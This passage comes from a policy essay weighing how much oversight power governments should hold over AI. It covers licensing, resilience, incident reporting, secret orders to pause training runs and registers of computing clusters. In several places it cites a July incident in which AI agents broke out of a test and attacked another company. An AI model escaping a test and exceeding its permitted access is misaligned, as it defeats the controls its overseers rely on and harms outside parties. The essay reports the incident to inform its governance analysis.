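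Tokson answered that the principle would invalidate much of existing law. That seems right if the principle covers any disputed belief, since people disagree about the safety of pesticides and the value of speed limits. A version limited to severe restrictions and deeply controversial beliefs would avoid this problem, but it might also allow a modest licensing law.

People exposed to a danger also have a claim. A developer that releases a powerful model acts on its own contested belief that the model is safe, and puts at risk millions of people who may reasonably reject that belief. A defender of the principle can reply that the state, unlike a company, claims the right to rule people and can fine or imprison those who disobey, so it owes them a better explanation. This is a good reason to require a stronger justification for a licensing law than for a research grant, but it does not show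 that the state must let one group endanger another until everyone agrees about the risk.

Evidence can also make a belief less open to dispute. In 2026 a reasonable person could still reject a 10 percent estimate of the risk of human extinction, but not the fact that AI agents broke out of a test in July. That incident alone can justify a law that requires secure testing and prompt reports, but a power to halt all AI development would need to be justified by the more contested extinction estimate.

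### Acts, omissions and the status quo

The fear of tyranny is contested too, but a legislature that acts on it by refusing to create a power restricts nobody, so Narayanan and Kapoor's principle does not apply. This asymmetry assumes that it is worse for a government to restrict people than to leave them exposed to harm.

Sunstein and Vermeule challenged that assumption in a 2005 article on capital punishment. A private person can usually leave others alone, but a government always decides what to permit, forbid and pay for, so its failure to act is also a policy. They argued that if executions deterred enough murders, a government that refused to carry them out could not excuse itself by saying that it had not killed the victims. Carol Steiker, a criminal law scholar, replied that a government, like a person, can intend some deaths and merely fail to prevent others, and that intentional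 killing is a distinct wrong.

Steiker's reply is strong for executions but offers little help with AI. A legislature intends neither catastrophe. Developers or their customers may do the harm if it withholds oversight powers, and later officials may if it grants them. Even when the state leaves developers alone, it enforces their contracts, protects their trade secrets and buys their models, so it is not neutral. The distinction between acts and omissions therefore cannot justify a default in favour of either side. It does help explain why people harmed by officials deserve strong remedies, because officials act in the public's name and people cannot lawfully refuse to obey them.

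A legislature might still favor whatever arrangement already exists, because new laws are expensive and existing institutions may reflect lessons that nobody has written down. In 2006, Bostrom and Ord proposed the reversal test for this kind of preference. Under the test, someone who thinks more of something would be bad should say whether less of it would be good. If they think both would be bad, they should explain why the present amount happens to be best.

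A civil libertarian who opposes a licensing law can pass the test by also opposing the White House's informal reviews, but someone who wants to keep those reviews and put nothing into law has more to justify. The status quo is also hard to identify when models improve every few months, because a country that leaves its laws unchanged will still face new dangers. The disruption from changing the law deserves some weight, but it is small compared with either catastrophe and can do little more than break a tie.

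### Resilience instead of control

Resilience is the capacity of a system to withstand harm and recover from it. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it can reduce AI risk with much less coercion than nonproliferation, their term for policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI. When malicious programs first spread across the internet, companies mainly responded by improving browsers and operating systems, testing software automatically and paying people who reported flaws, rather than by restricting access to computers. Tools that could find flaws much faster than any person were free to everyone, and defenders gained more from them than attackers did. Screening orders for synthetic DNA could also make a biological attack harder, whether or not the attacker had help from AI.

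Narayanan and Kapoor accept that government help with security might have reduced the damage when 15-year-olds were able to bring down major websites. They also accept that attackers can use a new AI capability at once, while hospitals and power companies adopt new defenses slowly. But they think restricting models would be a brittle defense, because it would fail as soon as someone found a cheap way to build similar models.

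In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan still called resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks. By then they expected AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they took seriously the possibility that AI would automate AI research.

The most obvious practical objection to relying on resilience is that it is being neglected. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that American critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks. Narayanan and Kapoor blame the neglect on a federal government in which too many people can block a decision. If they are right, resilience may come too late. But a government that cannot pay for better security at hospitals may not run a good licensing agency either.

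Resilience also involves some coercion. Narayanan and Kapoor's measures include transparency requirements and compulsory reports of harm, which are both mild oversight powers. They also admit that open models and competing regulators would make society more resilient if AI develops like earlier technologies, but might make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend pursuing such measures cautiously and being ready to change course.

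The most fundamental objection is that humanity can't recover from extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that an AI system has to prove reliable in minor tasks before anyone gives it important ones, and that a dangerously unreliable system would fail those earlier tests. The July break-in partly supports them, since OpenAI discovered the problem during a test and changed its practices. But the test was itself dangerous, because the agents attacked another company from inside it.

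Resilience can strengthen the case for an oversight power. Suppose, again with invented figures, that better defenses cut the chance of an AI catastrophe from 8 percent to 4 percent. That is below the earlier threshold of 5 percent, so the power is no longer worthwhile. But if the country also protects its courts and press well enough to halve the risk of entrenched abuse, the threshold falls to 2.5 percent and the power is worthwhile again.

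### A default for each kind of power

The arguments for a general presumption are much stronger for some powers than for others. The speed of AI is a reason to require early warnings, but hardly a reason to let officials seize computers without saying why. A legislature could therefore set a different default for each kind of power.

In a 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor suggest one way to grade interventions, which is to treat them as more extraordinary the more they restrict people before any harm has occurred, burden people other than those who would do the harm, or bypass normal lawmaking. This works well for misuse, where the developer is a third party, but less well for loss of control, where the developer has built the dangerous system.

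It may be better to grade powers by how easily officials could abuse them without anyone noticing or being able to stop it. Secrecy keeps courts and voters from learning of an abuse. An open-ended power continues without anyone having to defend it again. Officials can use a general power for purposes its sponsors never considered.

| Power | Starting presumption | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
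| Incident reports, disclosure, outside audits | In favor | Evidence that officials would misuse the information and that the law could not prevent it |
| A public, time-limited order against one model, with a right of appeal | Neither way | Not applicable; the better case wins |
| Secret, open-ended or general powers | Against | Strong evidence that a narrower or more open power would fail |

The presumption in favor of disclosure is the easiest to defend, because it carries little danger from officials and the information is useful whichever risk turns out to be larger. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose licensing but regard transparency as helpful on any view of AI. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* argues that the existing European duty to report incidents has important limits, and uses the July break-in to show how similar events could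 go unreported.

Reports do not stop a dangerous model, as an AI specialist may object, but the evidence for overturning the presumption against broad powers would come from them. A civil libertarian may fear that reporting is the first step toward control. Narayanan and Kapoor ask anyone who proposes new restrictions to say where they would stop, and a graded default writes those limits into law. This assumes that courts can enforce them. In a country without independent courts, even a duty to disclose may be dangerous.

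### A reporting system with safeguards

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a detailed reporting system that borrows from the rules regulators wrote for banks after the 2008 financial crisis. The system would cover models that companies use internally. Company staff, outside researchers and government evaluators would report dangerous capabilities and security breaches to a government coordinator, who would alert groups of experts ready to respond.

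A second part of the system would tighten controls on a model according to three scores. The first estimates how much damage the model could do if it went wrong, by multiplying its training compute by factors for its autonomy and reach. The second counts the hours experts have spent trying to make it fail, with provisional weights of 1 for an hour by someone who can examine the model's internals and 0.2 for an hour by someone who can only send it questions. The third measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. Under a graded default, the reporting part would start with a presumption in its favor, and the controls would need a separate justification.

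Mehta is unusually direct about the danger from the state, warning that the coordinator could use safety reports to spy on companies' capabilities, force them to build in secret access for the government, or punish those that fell out of favor. To prevent this, the law under Mehta's proposal would limit what officials may do with the data and penalize other uses. Companies would submit evidence of capabilities and security, but not model weights or users' data. An oversight board with members from AI companies and civil society would publish reports on who had seen which information. Courts could review major decisions, and the system would lapse unless the legislature renewed it.

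These safeguards fit the graded default well, but they have weaknesses. The reports could still contain transcripts and records of successful attacks, which would be very useful to an intelligence agency seeking new hacking methods. Penalties for misuse depend on prosecutors who may answer to the president. The system would also begin as a voluntary pilot under existing authority, without those penalties, because only a statute can create them. Mehta, who admits that a hostile government could inherit the system, wants the safeguards in place from the start. During the pilot, companies could at least insist on a written agreement that limits how officials use the reports and requires officials to delete them when the pilot ends.

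### A secret order to stop a training run

Suppose intelligence officials discover that foreign spies have entered an AI company's network and plan to copy a model as soon as its training ends. The officials want to order the company to stop the training run and keep the order secret, because a public order would warn the spies. The graded default presumes against this power, so supporters of the power must show that an open order would fail, and in this case they probably can.

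The government can justify keeping an order to stop a training run secret from spies, and therefore from the public for a time, but not from judges and legislators. Under American surveillance law, the attorney general can approve surveillance immediately in an emergency but must apply to a court within seven days. An order to stop a training run could likewise take effect immediately and lapse after seven days unless a judge extended it, after hearing from a lawyer with a security clearance who argued the company's side. Congressional leaders of both parties would learn of the order the same day. The government would later have to disclose that the order had existed, even if some technical details stayed secret.

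A short pause does limited harm because developers save copies of a model during training and can usually resume from the latest one. A long pause could decide which company leads the industry. The law would therefore need to cap the total length of all pause orders against the same company, or a president could use a series of short orders to stop a critic's company for six months.

Forbidding the company to talk about the order would raise constitutional questions too. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark and Scher, 2025) finds that the Constitution significantly constrains AI regulation, and examines how the First Amendment and other provisions apply to licensing AI models and classifying AI research.

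The design fails if the dangerous run belongs to the government, because officials would have to issue the order against their own project. In *Locked Down*, Leicht wants security powers divided between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the executive and the legislature, and between government and outside bodies. Congress could follow that advice by letting an independent inspector apply to the same court for an order against a government project.

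### A permanent register of large computing clusters

A register of all large computing clusters looks like ordinary disclosure, which counts in its favor under the graded default, but it would also be permanent and general, which counts against it. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report clusters able to perform 100 billion billion operations per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

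A register of computing clusters stops nothing by itself, but officials cannot enforce an order to stop a training run on a cluster they don't know about. An abusive government could use the same register to decide which computers to seize, and a saboteur could use it to choose targets. The best way to resolve this conflict is to consider each kind of information separately. The owner, location and capacity of a cluster reveal little that officials could not learn from building permits and electricity use, so the presumption should favor registering them. The names of a cluster's customers and the nature of their work would let officials monitor research and business across the economy, so officials should need a separate order for each inquiry into them.

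What counts as "large" will also change. If the price of computing halved every two years (an illustrative rate), a cluster that cost $100 million today would cost about $3 million in ten years. A register with a fixed threshold would then cover many universities and hospitals. But better training methods may let developers build a dangerous model with less computing, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Congress would have to review the threshold regularly and could not safely leave the choice to the agency that keeps the register.

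The duty to register should therefore expire unless Congress renews it, even if the need for a register seems permanent. Officials would keep what they had already learned, but the list would become less useful within a few years as companies replaced their chips and built clusters they no longer had to report.
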